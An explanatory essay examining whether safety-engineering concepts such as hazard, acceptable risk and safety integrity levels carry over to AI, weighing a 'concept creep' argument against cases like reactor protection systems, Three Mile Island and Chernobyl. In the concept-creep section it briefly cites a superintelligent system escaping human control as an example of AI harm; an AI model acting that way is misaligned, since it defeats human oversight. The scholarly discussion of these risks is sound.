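# Do safety concepts from systems without AI transfer to AI systems embedded in society?

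## What does safety mean for systems without AI?

Safety engineering tries to keep the harm from aircraft, reactors, chemical plants, railways and machinery to a level people will accept. Safety engineers developed their vocabulary for traditional systems, which are engineered systems that use no machine learning (software that learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote). Companies, regulators and researchers now apply the same vocabulary to AI, but they disagree about how well it fits. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that older systems could do only certain kinds of harm because their complexity and their reach into society were limited, and that AI loosens both limits. Judging that argument requires some knowledge of the older terms, which are more exact than everyday usage and sometimes a bit odd.

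### From hazard to acceptable risk

A system is a set of parts that work together to do something, and people can be among the parts. Somebody has to decide what counts as part of it. For a protective device on a machine, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004) includes everything the device needs to work: the sensor, the control logic, the motor or valve that the logic operates, and any critical action by a human operator.

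A hazard is a state or event of a system that can lead to harm. For example, too much pressure in a boiler is a hazard because the boiler could burst and injure someone. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft international standards, divides likelihood into how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often the dangerous event happens, and what chance people then have of avoiding or limiting the harm. The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them, which makes risk an expected value. The chapter *Definitions and Terminology* traces this idea to a 1711 paper by De Moivre. *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* explains that engineers often cannot determine how losses are distributed across possible outcomes, so they cautiously use the worst case instead.

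A thing is safe if its risks are acceptable, even if they are not zero. This classic definition comes from William Lowrance's *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976), a study he carried out under the US National Academy of Sciences. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990) similarly define safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) builds on Lowrance and adds only the source of the harm to the ISO/IEC wording, defining AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

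Under this definition, a safe system can still kill someone, and a system can become unsafe without changing if people stop accepting its risk. Because protection covers only hazards that somebody has recognised, ISO and IEC advise standards writers to avoid "safe" as an adjective where they can, and to write "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", so that nobody reads the label as a guarantee.

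### A pressure vessel

For example, a steel vessel in a chemical plant might hold a reacting mixture. The hazard is pressure above what the wall can withstand. Possible causes include a feed valve sticking open, a sensor reading low, or an operator adding too much reactant. If the vessel ruptures, the harm is the death of a worker standing nearby.

The engineers first look for a design that removes the hazard, such as a reaction that runs at lower pressure. ISO and IEC rank inherently safe design above guards and protective devices, and rank those above warnings and instructions, because guards fail and people ignore instructions. If some hazard remains, the engineers add barriers. In one specification from IEC (2022), a valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, and should reduce the risk by a factor of 150.

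Where might a number like 150 come from? Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, sets out the arithmetic for the UK's Health and Safety Executive. Risk is frequency times consequence. The valve makes ruptures rarer without making them milder, so the consequence cancels and only the frequencies matter:

required risk reduction = frequency without the valve ÷ tolerable frequency

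highest allowable chance that the valve fails when needed = 1 ÷ required risk reduction

If a fatal rupture would happen about once in 10 years without the valve, and the tolerable frequency is once in 1,500 years, the valve must reduce that frequency by a factor of 150. It may therefore fail at most once in every 150 times the plant needs it. IEC sorts such requirements into four safety integrity levels. Level 1 covers reductions between 10 and 100, level 2 between 100 and 1,000, and so on up to 100,000 at the top of level 4. This valve belongs in level 2. The standard requires more rigorous engineering at higher levels.

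The starting figure of once in 10 years is easy to manipulate. An engineer who assumes that the plant's ordinary control system almost never fails can calculate that no valve is needed. Brown points out that IEC's rules prevent this. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, nobody may claim that it fails dangerously less often than once per 100,000 hours, or roughly once in 11 years.

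The engineers could also split the job between two barriers. If one fails one time in 10 and the other fails one time in 15, they multiply to the same factor of 150, but only if they fail independently. If both read the same pressure sensor, a single broken sensor disables both. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that makes many parts, copies or users fail together.

If the plant's risk with the valve is still above the tolerable level, the engineers reduce it further and repeat the assessment. Otherwise, the plant may run. The figure of once in 1,500 years is an input to this calculation, and somebody had to choose it.

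### Why a part cannot be safe by itself

It makes much more sense to ask whether the valve is reliable than whether it is safe, because its safety depends on how fast pressure builds in this vessel, where the valve vents and who works next to the vent. IEC's 2004 guide gives the example of a machine whose rotating blade sits under a hinged cover. Lifting the cover by 5 mm must switch off the motor and apply a brake, and the blade must stop within one second. If this fails, the injury might be a bruise or an amputated hand. Workers might lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. The same switch could therefore be good enough on one machine but far from good enough on another. Even on a single machine, the requirement applies to the switch, circuit, motor and brake together.

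A component can meet its specification exactly and still be involved in an accident if the specification was wrong for the plant around it. IEC's 2022 overview reports supporting evidence from a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery. The primary cause was a faulty specification in 44% of the incidents, faulty design or implementation in 15%, and changes made after the system entered service in 20%. The sample is small and covers only two industries.

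Electropedia's *safety*, an entry in IEC's online dictionary, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside" from the units under consideration, so how much counts as context depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Habli draws it very wide. He includes other software, hardware, the physical surroundings, the people who use the AI system, and social and political conditions, such as a hospital's reliance on technology to make up for a shortage of staff. The same reasoning applies to a brake or a blade. It also explains why his definition refers to the use of AI, since calling a model "safe" without stating its use is about as meaningful as calling a valve safe when it isn't installed in anything.

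### Who decides what is acceptable

Lowrance's idea implies a division of labour. In *Public safety*, a 1976 *Physics Today* editorial on the book, Harold Davis wrote that scientists and engineers can measure or estimate a risk, and then the public or its representatives must decide whether to accept it. In the 1990 ISO and IEC guide, evaluating risk is likewise "an empirical scientific activity", while judging safety depends on the society concerned. The 2014 edition ties tolerable risk to "the current values of society".

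In practice, according to Brown, the judgement draws on regulators' guidelines, the law, industry standards, expert advice, agreements between the parties, and the views of those exposed to the danger. Occasionally we can see the reasoning behind a numerical limit. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recount how Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper bound for nuclear power of about one death per 10,000 people per year. Starr based this seemingly technical figure on the claim that people already accept about that much risk from routine living.

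Fischhoff (1994) argues in *Acceptable Risk* that judging whether a risk is acceptable requires considering the technology's benefits and the views of everyone who may be exposed. Starr's comparison is incomplete by that standard. People who accept the dangers of driving get to drive, but they might not accept an equal danger from a reactor whose electricity goes elsewhere.

The separation between measuring risk and judging its acceptability is also incomplete. Starr noticed that many people consider one person disabled for a year worse than 365 people disabled for a day each, although the total number of lost days is the same. Anyone adding up severity has to decide whether to count these as equal before asking whether the risk is acceptable. Habli goes further and calls risk itself a social construct, shaped by uncertainties that are hard to quantify. That seems about right for the severity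 of a harm and for how people will actually use a new tool, but it seems too strong for the valve, since a test rig can measure how often it sticks.

### Which harms counted

Health came first, then property, and the environment later. The 1990 guide defines harm as physical injury or damage to health or property. The 1999 edition added the environment, as Electropedia's *harm* (2013) records, and the 2014 edition dropped the word "physical" before "injury". Habli lists damage to psychological health among the more recent additions. He also separates harms by intent: unintended harm is an accident, and malicious harm is a matter for security. (A surgeon's incision is intended harm too, but the expected benefit can justify it.)

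The most relevant standard here is IEC 61508, which covers protective systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts, such as emergency shutdown systems, railway signalling and anti-lock brakes. IEC published it in 1998 and revised it in 2010, and other committees have adapted it for particular industries. Fearnley and Habli take their baseline for "safety" partly from this standard, because engineers and regulators work with it daily. Under the standard, a hazard analysis starts from the list of harms, and engineers derive design requirements only from hazards that lead to a harm on that list.

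But the list of harms has varied. In IEC's 2004 guide, damage to property or the environment counts only if it leads to human injury. The 2010 edition of the standard counts both as harms in their own right. That year, ISO (2010) excluded property, the environment and domestic animals from its general standard for machinery, while an IEC guide quoted in another Electropedia entry, *harm* (2013), included livestock. Committees chose these lists to suit the equipment they were covering. A harm's absence from earlier lists is therefore a weak argument against adding it, though it is no argument for adding it either, and people dispute which harms belong on a list for AI. None of these definitions includes damage to a community or an institution.

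### Concepts, methods and limits

Safety engineering includes concepts, methods and numerical limits, and some of these could transfer to AI without the others. The concepts are the ones above: hazard, harm, risk, acceptability, and safety as a property of a whole system in its context. The methods are the procedures engineers use to apply these concepts.

The first method is hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause harm. In fault tree analysis, a common version, the engineer starts from an unwanted event such as a rupture and works backwards through the combinations of faults that could produce it. In STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), another version, the engineer looks for unsafe control actions instead of broken parts.

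A safety case, which comes later in the process, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. Habli values safety cases because they make implicit reasoning explicit, so others can check whether the evidence is sufficient and the assumptions hold.

The definitions part of IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), offers a "risk-based conceptual framework and example techniques" and leaves it to others to decide which integrity level a given function needs. The lowest failure rates that engineers may specify as targets for a single system are one failure per 100,000 demands if it acts only when called on, and one dangerous failure per billion hours if it works continuously. A note explains that these figures represent what relatively complex systems can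 achieve "at the present time", so nobody should expect them to apply unchanged to a different technology.

Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can measure, but a software error is a systematic fault, present from the start, and IEC concedes that nobody can in general assign a probability to such faults. It still lets engineers claim the target figure if they have met all the standard's requirements, so for software the figure partly reflects how carefully they worked. The concept of risk could therefore apply to an AI system even if the usual way of justifying the figure fails. A third edition under the same title, IEC (2026), adds a clarification about AI to the scope. Voting on it closed in November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

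### Complexity, reach and embedding

The claim that "AI is more complex and more deeply woven into society" also combines changes in complexity, societal reach and social embedding, which can happen separately. Complexity is the degree to which a system's behaviour depends on interactions that are hard to specify, predict or trace. IEC counts a system as low-complexity only if engineers know how each component can fail and can completely determine what the system does under fault conditions. A few switches that cut power to a motor meet this definition. Societal reach is how many people, sectors and institutions a system can affect, and how fast. A system is socially embedded when people and institutions have changed what they do because they rely on it.

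In the pressure vessel example, each of these can change without the others. If a program that weighs forty sensor readings replaces the valve's simple trigger, complexity rises but the number of people in danger stays the same. If the original valve is installed in ten thousand plants, its reach rises and any design flaw is present in all of them, though the valve is no more complex. If the valve instead stays in its one plant for twenty years, and over that time the managers stop training operators to watch the gauge and move the canteen next door, the valve fails no more often than when it was new. But when it fails, nobody is watching and more people are close enough to be hurt.

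## Why might limits on older systems have limited their harms?

Fearnley and Habli write that systems without AI are only so complex and reach only so far into society, and that this limits both which harms they could do and how serious those harms could be. They also write that ideas of safety change as systems become more complex and more socially embedded. Their argument combines five claims that need different kinds of evidence.

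| Claim | Kind of claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Traditional systems had limited complexity and reach. | Historical | Records of how these systems worked, what they were connected to and who depended on them |
| 2. Those limits constrained the kinds and degrees of harm they could do. | Causal | Comparisons of systems that differ in complexity or reach, counting harms of every kind |
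| 3. Safety engineers fitted their concept of safety to those harms. | Historical and causal | Signs that committees chose their lists of harms because of what the systems could do |
| 4. AI loosens the limits, so it can do harms that older systems could not. | Causal | Cases of such harm, with reasons to think a simpler or smaller system could not have caused it |
| 5. As a result, the concept of safety has widened. | Conceptual and causal | Uses of the word over time, and reasons to credit the technology instead of politics or funding |

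Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, older systems might have harmed communities in ways that engineers never recorded. The engineers' list of harms would then reflect what they looked for, regardless of what the machines could do. Or AI might cause new kinds of harm, while the meaning of "safety" widened mostly because governments and funders found the broader meaning useful.

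Fearnley and Habli hedge some of this, writing that the traditional list of harms "arguably" reflects the systems engineers dealt with, and that technology drives the change in the concept "amongst other things". But elsewhere they call the change a "direct consequence" of technological advancement, which is much harder to establish.

### Where the picture of simple systems comes from

Fearnley and Habli base the claim that older systems were simple on *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), a white paper about patient safety. It describes industrial systems of the 1970s as using little information technology, because computers were still bulky and immature. Support functions were therefore few, simple and mostly independent of one another. Subsystems and sectors were not closely integrated, and people could generally follow what was going on. The white paper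 calls such systems loosely coupled, meaning that their parts don't depend closely on one another.

Hollnagel and colleagues write that safety engineers of the period assumed that equipment was well designed and maintained, procedures were complete and correct, workers behaved as they were trained to, and designers had foreseen every contingency. They concede that these assumptions were "probably never completely correct", but say people considered them reasonable in the 1970s.

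They wanted to show that hospitals had been wrong to copy industry's assumptions from the 1990s onwards, not to write a history of industry. A nurse or doctor in an emergency department constantly adjusts to missing information, too little time and patients with several illnesses at once. Nobody could write complete instructions for this work. If staff read all fifty or more pages of a guideline on headache or asthma every time such a patient arrived, they would have almost no time left to treat anyone.

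Hollnagel and colleagues use the name Safety-I for the approach that hospitals copied. It defines safety as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. When something goes wrong, investigators look for the part or person that failed, then fix the problem or add a barrier. Hollnagel and colleagues propose an alternative, Safety-II, which defines safety as the ability to make as many things as possible go right. Its supporters study ordinary work, because the adjustments that usually keep patients safe can occasionally combine to hurt one. They recommend using both approaches, since most accidents are still simple enough for Safety-I.

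Hollnagel and colleagues contrast 1970s factories with the hospitals of the 1990s and 2010s, a difference that did not depend on modern AI. Fearnley and Habli instead contrast systems without AI with systems that have it. A busy hospital in 2015 therefore counts as complex in the first contrast but simple in the second. In 2015, Hollnagel and colleagues still classed aviation, mining and manufacturing as "tractable", meaning that people could follow and describe how they worked. Their white paper therefore supports the narrower claim that some industries were, and perhaps still are, fairly simple to understand.

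Even that claim has little support. The description of the 1970s is a paragraph of background without data, and Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, disputes the history. The white paper also barely covers societal reach. Low integration between sectors does not mean that few people are in danger, since a dam with hardly any links to other systems can still endanger everyone downstream.

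### The nuclear power example

Fearnley and Habli illustrate the limits with nuclear power. In their account, the engineers who wrote safety rules for reactors knew which processes and procedures the rules had to cover, what counted as a failure and what could cause one. The plants were largely closed systems, so assessing their safety mainly meant following rules and providing technical redundancy (spare equipment that can do the same job).

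Much of the description of US reactors in the National Research Council's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (1997) fits the idea that limits on older systems may have limited their harms. A reactor's protection system is separate from the equipment that runs the plant day to day. It monitors measurements such as temperature and pressure, and shuts the reactor down if the plant leaves a predefined set of conditions. There are usually four parallel monitoring channels, and any two can trigger a shutdown, so a single faulty channel can neither prevent a necessary shutdown nor cause an unnecessary one.

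This arrangement makes the risk easy to calculate. Suppose each channel fails one time in 100, independently of the others. The system fails to respond only if at least three of the four channels fail together:

chance of no shutdown = 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.000004

That is about four in a million, compared with one in 100 for a single channel. The calculation requires a short list of parts, known failure rates and independent channels, which is roughly what Fearnley and Habli mean by a well-defined system.

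But the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked for the 1997 study because reactors were becoming harder to assess in this way. Plant owners were replacing analogue controls with digital ones, though without machine learning, and nearly all of the 109 reactors then operating in the United States already had some digital components. The National Research Council committee warned that digital controls could introduce new failure modes. If all four channels run the same program, for instance, one programming error would be a common-cause failure, and the figure of four in a million would no longer apply. The committee concluded that standard methods of safety assessment still worked for digital systems, but that most practical digital systems could not be tested exhaustively.

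Limited complexity made a reactor's safety easier to assess, but it did not by itself keep the possible harm small. Engineers can understand exactly how a reactor shuts down, and the damage can still be enormous if it fails to shut down. The committee noted the "potentially far greater consequences" of nuclear accidents when it compared reactors with other uses of digital control.

### Do limits on a system limit its harms?

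Fearnley and Habli do not explain how the limits would constrain harm, but for limited reach an explanation is fairly easy to supply. Systemic harm is damage to communities, institutions or social structures that is more than a sum of separate injuries. It usually requires a system to affect many people in a patterned way, as when a lending system denies loans to a whole ethnic group. A press that one worker operates can crush that worker's hand, but it cannot affect people in this way. Limited reach could therefore rule out some kinds of harm entirely, as well as reduce the number of victims.

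It is less clear whether older systems' simplicity limited their harms. A valve that only opens and closes can go wrong in far fewer ways than a chatbot that can discuss anything. But a very simple program could cause widespread distress by sending the same cruel message to a million people. Fearnley and Habli name complexity, adaptability, interactivity and scale as four changes that came with AI. For psychological harm, interactivity probably matters more than complexity, because older systems such as boilers could not hold a conversation with a lonely teenager.

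In their white paper on hospitals, Hollnagel and colleagues argue that growing complexity changed how accidents happen and how people should manage them. But in the two accidents they describe in most detail, a cancer patient received four times the prescribed dose of a chemotherapy drug, and a surgeon amputated the wrong leg of a diabetic man. Any safety engineer in 1990 would have listed both injuries as possible harms. Complexity caused familiar harms in new ways. Fearnley and Habli need other evidence to show that it also creates new kinds of harm.

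Accident records cannot easily provide that evidence, because investigators tend to record only the harms on their list. If a factory's control system had weakened a town's institutions, nobody would have entered this in the accident log. Fearnley and Habli themselves write that safety engineers treated systemic injustice, "if at all", as a peripheral or secondary concern. Engineers could have paid it this little attention whether older systems did no such harm or a lot of it.

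*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a January draft by a York team that included Habli, makes the same argument about older systems but also gives three other reasons why the traditional list focuses on physical harm. Almost everybody agrees that physical harm is bad, so regulators can target it without much political dispute. It is also easier to see and measure than other harms, and it is what most people mean by danger. Any of these reasons could have kept engineers focused on injuries even if their systems had also been damaging communities.

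Standards committees covering different equipment listed different harms, which offers some support for the idea that engineers fitted the list to the equipment. Fearnley and Habli add that the concept grew out of discussions among customers, regulators, insurers, professional societies and standards bodies. But an insurer has reason to prefer losses it can price, however complex the system is. A good test would be a traditional system that clearly harmed a community or institution. If engineers at the time knew about the harm but left it off the list, the system's limits cannot explain the omission.

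### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli use the term "concept creep" for the widening of "safety". Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, introduced the term in 2016 to describe the gradual expansion of concepts related to harm. His six examples were abuse, addiction, bullying, mental disorder, prejudice and trauma. A concept creeps horizontally when people apply it to new kinds of thing, and vertically when they apply it to milder cases of the same thing.

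The concept of bullying has spread in both directions, as Haslam, Tse and De Deyne explain in *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization*. In the 1970s, psychologists used the word for aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and aimed at someone with less power. Its meaning later spread horizontally to include bullying among adults at work, shunning and online abuse. It also spread vertically to include acts that were unintentional, happened only once or targeted someone of equal or greater power.

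Fearnley and Habli find the same two movements in AI safety. Their horizontal examples include propaganda that weakens democratic institutions, biased decisions about jobs and loans, and a superintelligent system that escapes human control. Their vertical examples are chatbots that make users anxious or depressed, and social media algorithms that encourage compulsive use.

The superintelligence example is an awkward fit because human extinction looks like a familiar harm, death, at an extreme scale. Fearnley and Habli reply that worries about existential risk also include the loss of human agency and of humanity's ability to create value. Those losses are new kinds of harm, but mass death still seems to belong under the old definition.

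To show that the concept of safety has widened, Fearnley and Habli quote government bodies, research institutes and academic papers that use "safety" in the broader sense. These quotations show that many people now use the word this way, but not how common the usage is or that the same people used to mean something narrower. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are tracking two differences at once, between earlier and later uses and between safety in general and AI safety. If AI researchers borrowed the word from engineers and gave it their own meaning, the engineers' concept may not have changed. Fearnley and Habli respond that many authors see AI safety as an extension or a special case of safety engineering.

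Psychologists have measured creep more directly. Haslam and colleagues describe a study that used computational methods to track how often certain words appeared, and how broad their meanings were, in about 800,000 abstracts of psychology articles from 1970 to 2018. Several words became more common and some became broader. "Addiction", for instance, came to refer less to drugs and more to activities such as gaming.

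A second study they describe tested critics' long-standing complaint that each new edition of the American psychiatric manual made it easier to count as mentally ill. Fabiano and Haslam pooled studies in which clinicians had diagnosed the same people using successive editions, and found no general loosening of the criteria between 1980 and 2013, although those for some disorders, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had clearly widened.

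The same design would work for safety. Researchers could ask assessors to judge a fixed set of incidents, involving both AI and older systems, under the 1990 definition of harm, the 2014 definition and those that AI institutes now use. This would separate changes in the concept from changes in the incidents people face.

### Two starting points from York

How far the meaning of "safety" has expanded also depends on where it started, and Fearnley and Habli's work uses two different starting points. In the January draft, Fearnley and colleagues start from physical harm to people, property or the environment. They mention that engineers study mental overload in pilots, but say this is usually because an overloaded pilot might crash. In *Concept Creep*, published in October, Fearnley and Habli start from a list that already includes severe psychological injury, such as trauma.

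The two papers classify burnout differently. The January draft presents it as one of the psychological harms that safety assessments should start to include. Its example is Dora, an automated assistant that holds routine telephone consultations with patients in Britain's National Health Service. If Dora takes all the easy cases, clinicians see only the hard ones and may burn out sooner. The October paper gives "cognitive burnout" as an example of severe psychological damage that the traditional concept already covered.

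The kind of shift that AI is said to have caused depends on what safety used to cover. If it covered only physical harm, adding depression or anxiety brings in a new kind of harm, which is horizontal creep. If it already covered severe psychological injury, adding milder distress only lowers the threshold, which is vertical creep. The second case also weakens the claim that older systems could do only certain kinds of harm. If they could already traumatise people and burn them out, their limits at most made psychological harm rarer or confined it to fewer situations.

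The wording of the standards changed between editions, and "health" could include mental health, so the standards alone can't show which starting point is right. Anyone measuring creep from "the" traditional concept should say which year and document they mean.

### Has widened and ought to widen

Haslam considers the effects of "creep" mixed, though the word sounds like a complaint. A broader concept can help people recognise suffering that others used to ignore, but it can also trivialise the worst cases or make people oversensitive to minor ones. *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war* (McBain, 2022) describes how Haslam's paper drew him into political arguments he had not expected.

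Fearnley and Habli take the same position on AI. They expect a broader concept of safety to encourage more complete risk assessments and to make developers state which harms their safety cases address. They also describe disputes between research communities, and warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the word "operationally meaningless". They decline to say whether broadening the concept is progress.

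That restraint is justified, because the five claims could all be true without showing that the concept of safety ought to widen. Even if engineers built the old list of harms for old systems and AI can do other harms, that makes the list out of date only if a concept of safety should cover every serious harm its systems can do. Workplace safety is a counterexample. Employers can discriminate against people and make them redundant, but the US workplace safety regulator deals with physical harm and leaves those problems to others. The journalist Reed Albergotti, whom Fearnley and Habli quote, uses this comparison to argue against widening the concept of AI safety.

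Anyone arguing for a wider scope of safety has to show that the added harms matter, that safety engineers have methods to assess them, and that another field would not handle them better. Habli and McDermid (2024) had already asked whether the safety community could "realistically expand the scope of safety" to less tangible harms. In the January draft, Fearnley and colleagues argue that assessments should include psychological harm but not systemic harm.

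## Were systems without AI really simple and narrow in reach?

Many systems without AI were simple and narrow in reach, such as the valve on a pressure vessel. But Fearnley and Habli make this claim about traditional systems in general, and it fits ballistic missiles, reactors, benefit systems and security software poorly. Engineers and sociologists were saying so decades before chatbots became a concern.

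### Missiles that blew up in their silos

In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) argues over more than a hundred pages that "Safety-I", Hollnagel's account of past safety practice, is a straw man. She writes that in 40 years she has never met an engineer who believed that designers had foreseen everything that could go wrong. Anyone who believed that, she argues, would have to put the risk at zero and would have no reason to assess it. She thinks Hollnagel has confused workplace safety, which deals with ladders, hard hats and following procedures, with the engineering of safe products. By her account, the two fields separated around the 1930s.

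Her own history starts with military aircraft. The US Air Force lost 7,715 of them between 1952 and 1966, and 8,547 people died. It blamed most of the accidents on pilots, but it could not do that with the intercontinental missiles it built next, which had none. To save time, it built the missiles and their silos while still testing the designs. Each engineer was responsible for the safety of his own part, and many problems where the parts connected went unnoticed. Within 18 months of the Atlas F fleet becoming operational, four of its 71 missiles had exploded in their silos. The Air Force retired the Atlas F after less than two years, though it had planned to keep it for at least ten.

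These programmes gave rise to a discipline called System Safety. Its practitioners look for hazards while a design is still a concept, treat safety as a property of the whole system, and expect some accidents to happen even when every component meets its specification. In 1966 the Department of Defense required System Safety programmes in all its development and modification contracts. So engineers had a method for complex and dangerous systems before the 1970s, the decade that Hollnagel and colleagues use as their example of simplicity.

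Leveson has a rival method to promote, and she relies heavily on her own experience. She also concedes that the early work was secret and that System Safety is still little known outside the United States. Many engineers in 1970 may therefore have worked much as Hollnagel says, even if his description fits traditional systems as a group poorly.

System Safety is also evidence against the idea that engineers fitted their list of harms to the complexity of their machines. If they had, System Safety engineers, who worked on the most complex machines, should have had the longest list. But the US military's safety standard, as Leveson quotes it, covers death, injury, occupational illness, and damage to equipment, property or the environment. Some engineers add the loss of a mission. System Safety engineers do consider how politics, management and public opinion can contribute to an accident, but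 none of them list damage to these as a harm.

### What was already changing by 2004

In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Leveson listed seven changes since the Second World War that had made the usual explanations of accidents inadequate. Those explanations treat an accident as a chain of events, typically one broken part or human error leading to the next.

- New technology arrived faster than methods for making it safe. Early in the twentieth century a discovery took about 30 years to become a product, and by 2004 it took two or three.
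- Digital parts failed in new ways, and adding spare copies did not always help. NASA flew an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, and every software problem in the flight tests came from the extra code that managed the two versions.
- Lost or incorrect information could now cause physical, scientific or financial losses. Older models mostly assumed that accidents came from an uncontrolled release of energy.
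- Society could tolerate fewer accidents, because larger systems could hurt more people at once, and pollution and genetic damage could reach later generations.
- Components interacted in more ways than designers could plan for, and a disturbance in one part could spread a long way.
- People shared control with automated equipment, which led them into new kinds of mistakes.
- Individuals could no longer control the risks around them, so they expected governments to do it.

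Fearnley and Habli trace four changes to AI, but two of them, complexity and scale, are already on Leveson's list, which she drew up with aircraft, spacecraft and chemical plants in mind. The other two, adaptability and interactivity, fit AI better, because nothing on her list resembles a machine that keeps learning from its users or talks with them.

Even in 2004, Leveson did not think the basic problem was new. In the first half of the nineteenth century, high-pressure steam engines often exploded because engineers did not understand how pressure built up in a boiler or how corrosion affected it. Safety devices did not solve the problem of explosions. Accident rates fell only after the middle of the century, once engineers had worked out how boilers generate steam. A pressure vessel now looks like a textbook example of a simple system, so simplicity seems to depend partly on how well people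 understand a machine.

Her statements on this can seem inconsistent. In 2004 she wrote that engineers were building systems they could not intellectually manage, and in 2020 she objected when Hollnagel called some modern systems impossible to understand. The two positions are compatible if knowing how an aeroplane works is different from foreseeing every way its parts might interact. But that would mean traditional engineering already included both understandable and baffling systems before AI arrived.

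### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow made a similar distinction in the 1980s, after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, he uses two properties to predict which systems are prone to accidents that nobody could have anticipated.

The first property is interactive complexity, which means that two or more small failures can combine in ways that neither the designers nor the operators expected. Perrow called the opposite "linear". An assembly line is linear because a breakdown in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end. The second property is tight coupling, which means that the steps follow one another quickly in a fixed order with little slack, so one failure sets off others before anyone can intervene. A dam is linear but tightly coupled, while a university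 is complex but loosely coupled, since it can replace an absent lecturer or reverse a bad decision. Perrow thought that systems with both properties, such as nuclear plants, would eventually have accidents in which failures combine and spread, however hard people tried to prevent them. He called such accidents "normal" because the system's properties make them inevitable, even if they are rare.

*Book Review*, an Ohio University course summary of Perrow's 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, describes the accident at Three Mile Island. Two pumps in the secondary cooling system stopped. Emergency pumps started, but valves that maintenance workers had left closed two days earlier blocked the water. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened and then failed to close. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was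 shut. All this took 13 seconds. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes, and a third of the coolant escaped. Meanwhile, the operators cut back the emergency water supply, as they had been trained to do. About half the core melted. According to Perrow, three of the four failures had happened before, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone.

The reactor did shut down, but nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, and that heat caused the damage. Fearnley and Habli's picture of a well-defined system fits the shutdown equipment but fits the whole plant much less well.

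In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) question Perrow's pessimism about whether accidents are inevitable. They point out that the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy, which does add complexity. Engineers can also simplify a design, loosen its coupling or replace a dangerous material, and they can give a ship lifeboats without predicting every way it could sink. But Dulac and colleagues agree with Perrow that many traditional systems are complex and tightly coupled.

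In his well-known 1984 theory of accidents, Perrow also considered how far harm could spread. He divided victims into four groups: operators and other workers on site; passengers and other users; bystanders, such as people living under a flight path; and fetuses and future generations. Toxic chemicals or radiation can injure this fourth group, which gets none of the benefits.

But the four groups broaden who counts as a victim much more than what counts as harm. Perrow was interested in systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, or shorten or cripple the lives of many more. He left out ordinary pollution, because a factory that pollutes while running normally is not having an accident. A system that harms people by working as intended would fall outside his theory for the same reason.

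### Risks that left the factory

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck included ordinary pollution among the industrial dangers that he argued were "no longer tied to their place of origin" (Beck 1986, *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the first chapter of *Risk Society*). Trees were dying in Norway and Sweden, which had hardly any heavily polluting industry. Pesticides already off the market were turning up in breast milk. A nuclear accident could injure people born years later and far away. Beck also wrote that nobody can see or smell radiation, whereas people in the early nineteenth century could at least smell the Thames.

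Beck concluded that the old ways of calculating risk no longer worked, because they assumed local accidents with identifiable victims whom an insurer could compensate. He restated the point in *World at Risk*, a 2008 lecture. He argued that new risks cross borders, take so long to appear that nobody can say who will suffer from them, and have such long chains of causes that nobody can clearly assign responsibility, as in a financial crisis.

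Beck's evidence is enough to show that some traditional systems had enormous reach, but his conclusion about calculation goes too far. An engineer can still work out how often a relief valve may fail, and the result is useful to people near it. Beck also says that nuclear plants are "not privately insured or insurable". Leveson more carefully says that some countries exempted the industry from *full* third-party insurance, as the United States did with its Price-Anderson Act, and relied on government regulation instead. That exemption partly supports Beck, since governments don't usually exempt an industry from full insurance if its worst possible accident is small.

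### Chernobyl

Reactor four at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in April 1986. In *Risk and the New Modernity*, a review of Beck's book, Carter gives an early count of 200 people with acute radiation sickness, 28 of whom died, and compares the immediate toll to that of a minor air disaster. The United Nations committee on the effects of radiation later confirmed 134 cases and the same 28 deaths in 1986.

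After the Chernobyl accident, the authorities evacuated about 116,000 people from their homes in 1986 and moved some 220,000 others in later years. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, concluded that the damage to mental health was the largest public health problem the accident had caused. Anxiety levels in exposed groups were about twice as high as those in comparison groups, and exposed groups were three to four times as likely to report several unexplained physical symptoms. Some of that distress probably came from the collapse of the Soviet Union and the poverty that followed, and the Forum could not fully separate their effects from those of the accident.

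The Chernobyl reactor was a complex machine, but its complexity may not be the main reason it exploded. Perrow says Chernobyl was not really a system accident in his sense, because designers, managers and workers all made large, avoidable mistakes. According to the publisher's summary of his *Normal Accidents*, tests of a new safety system also helped bring on the meltdown.

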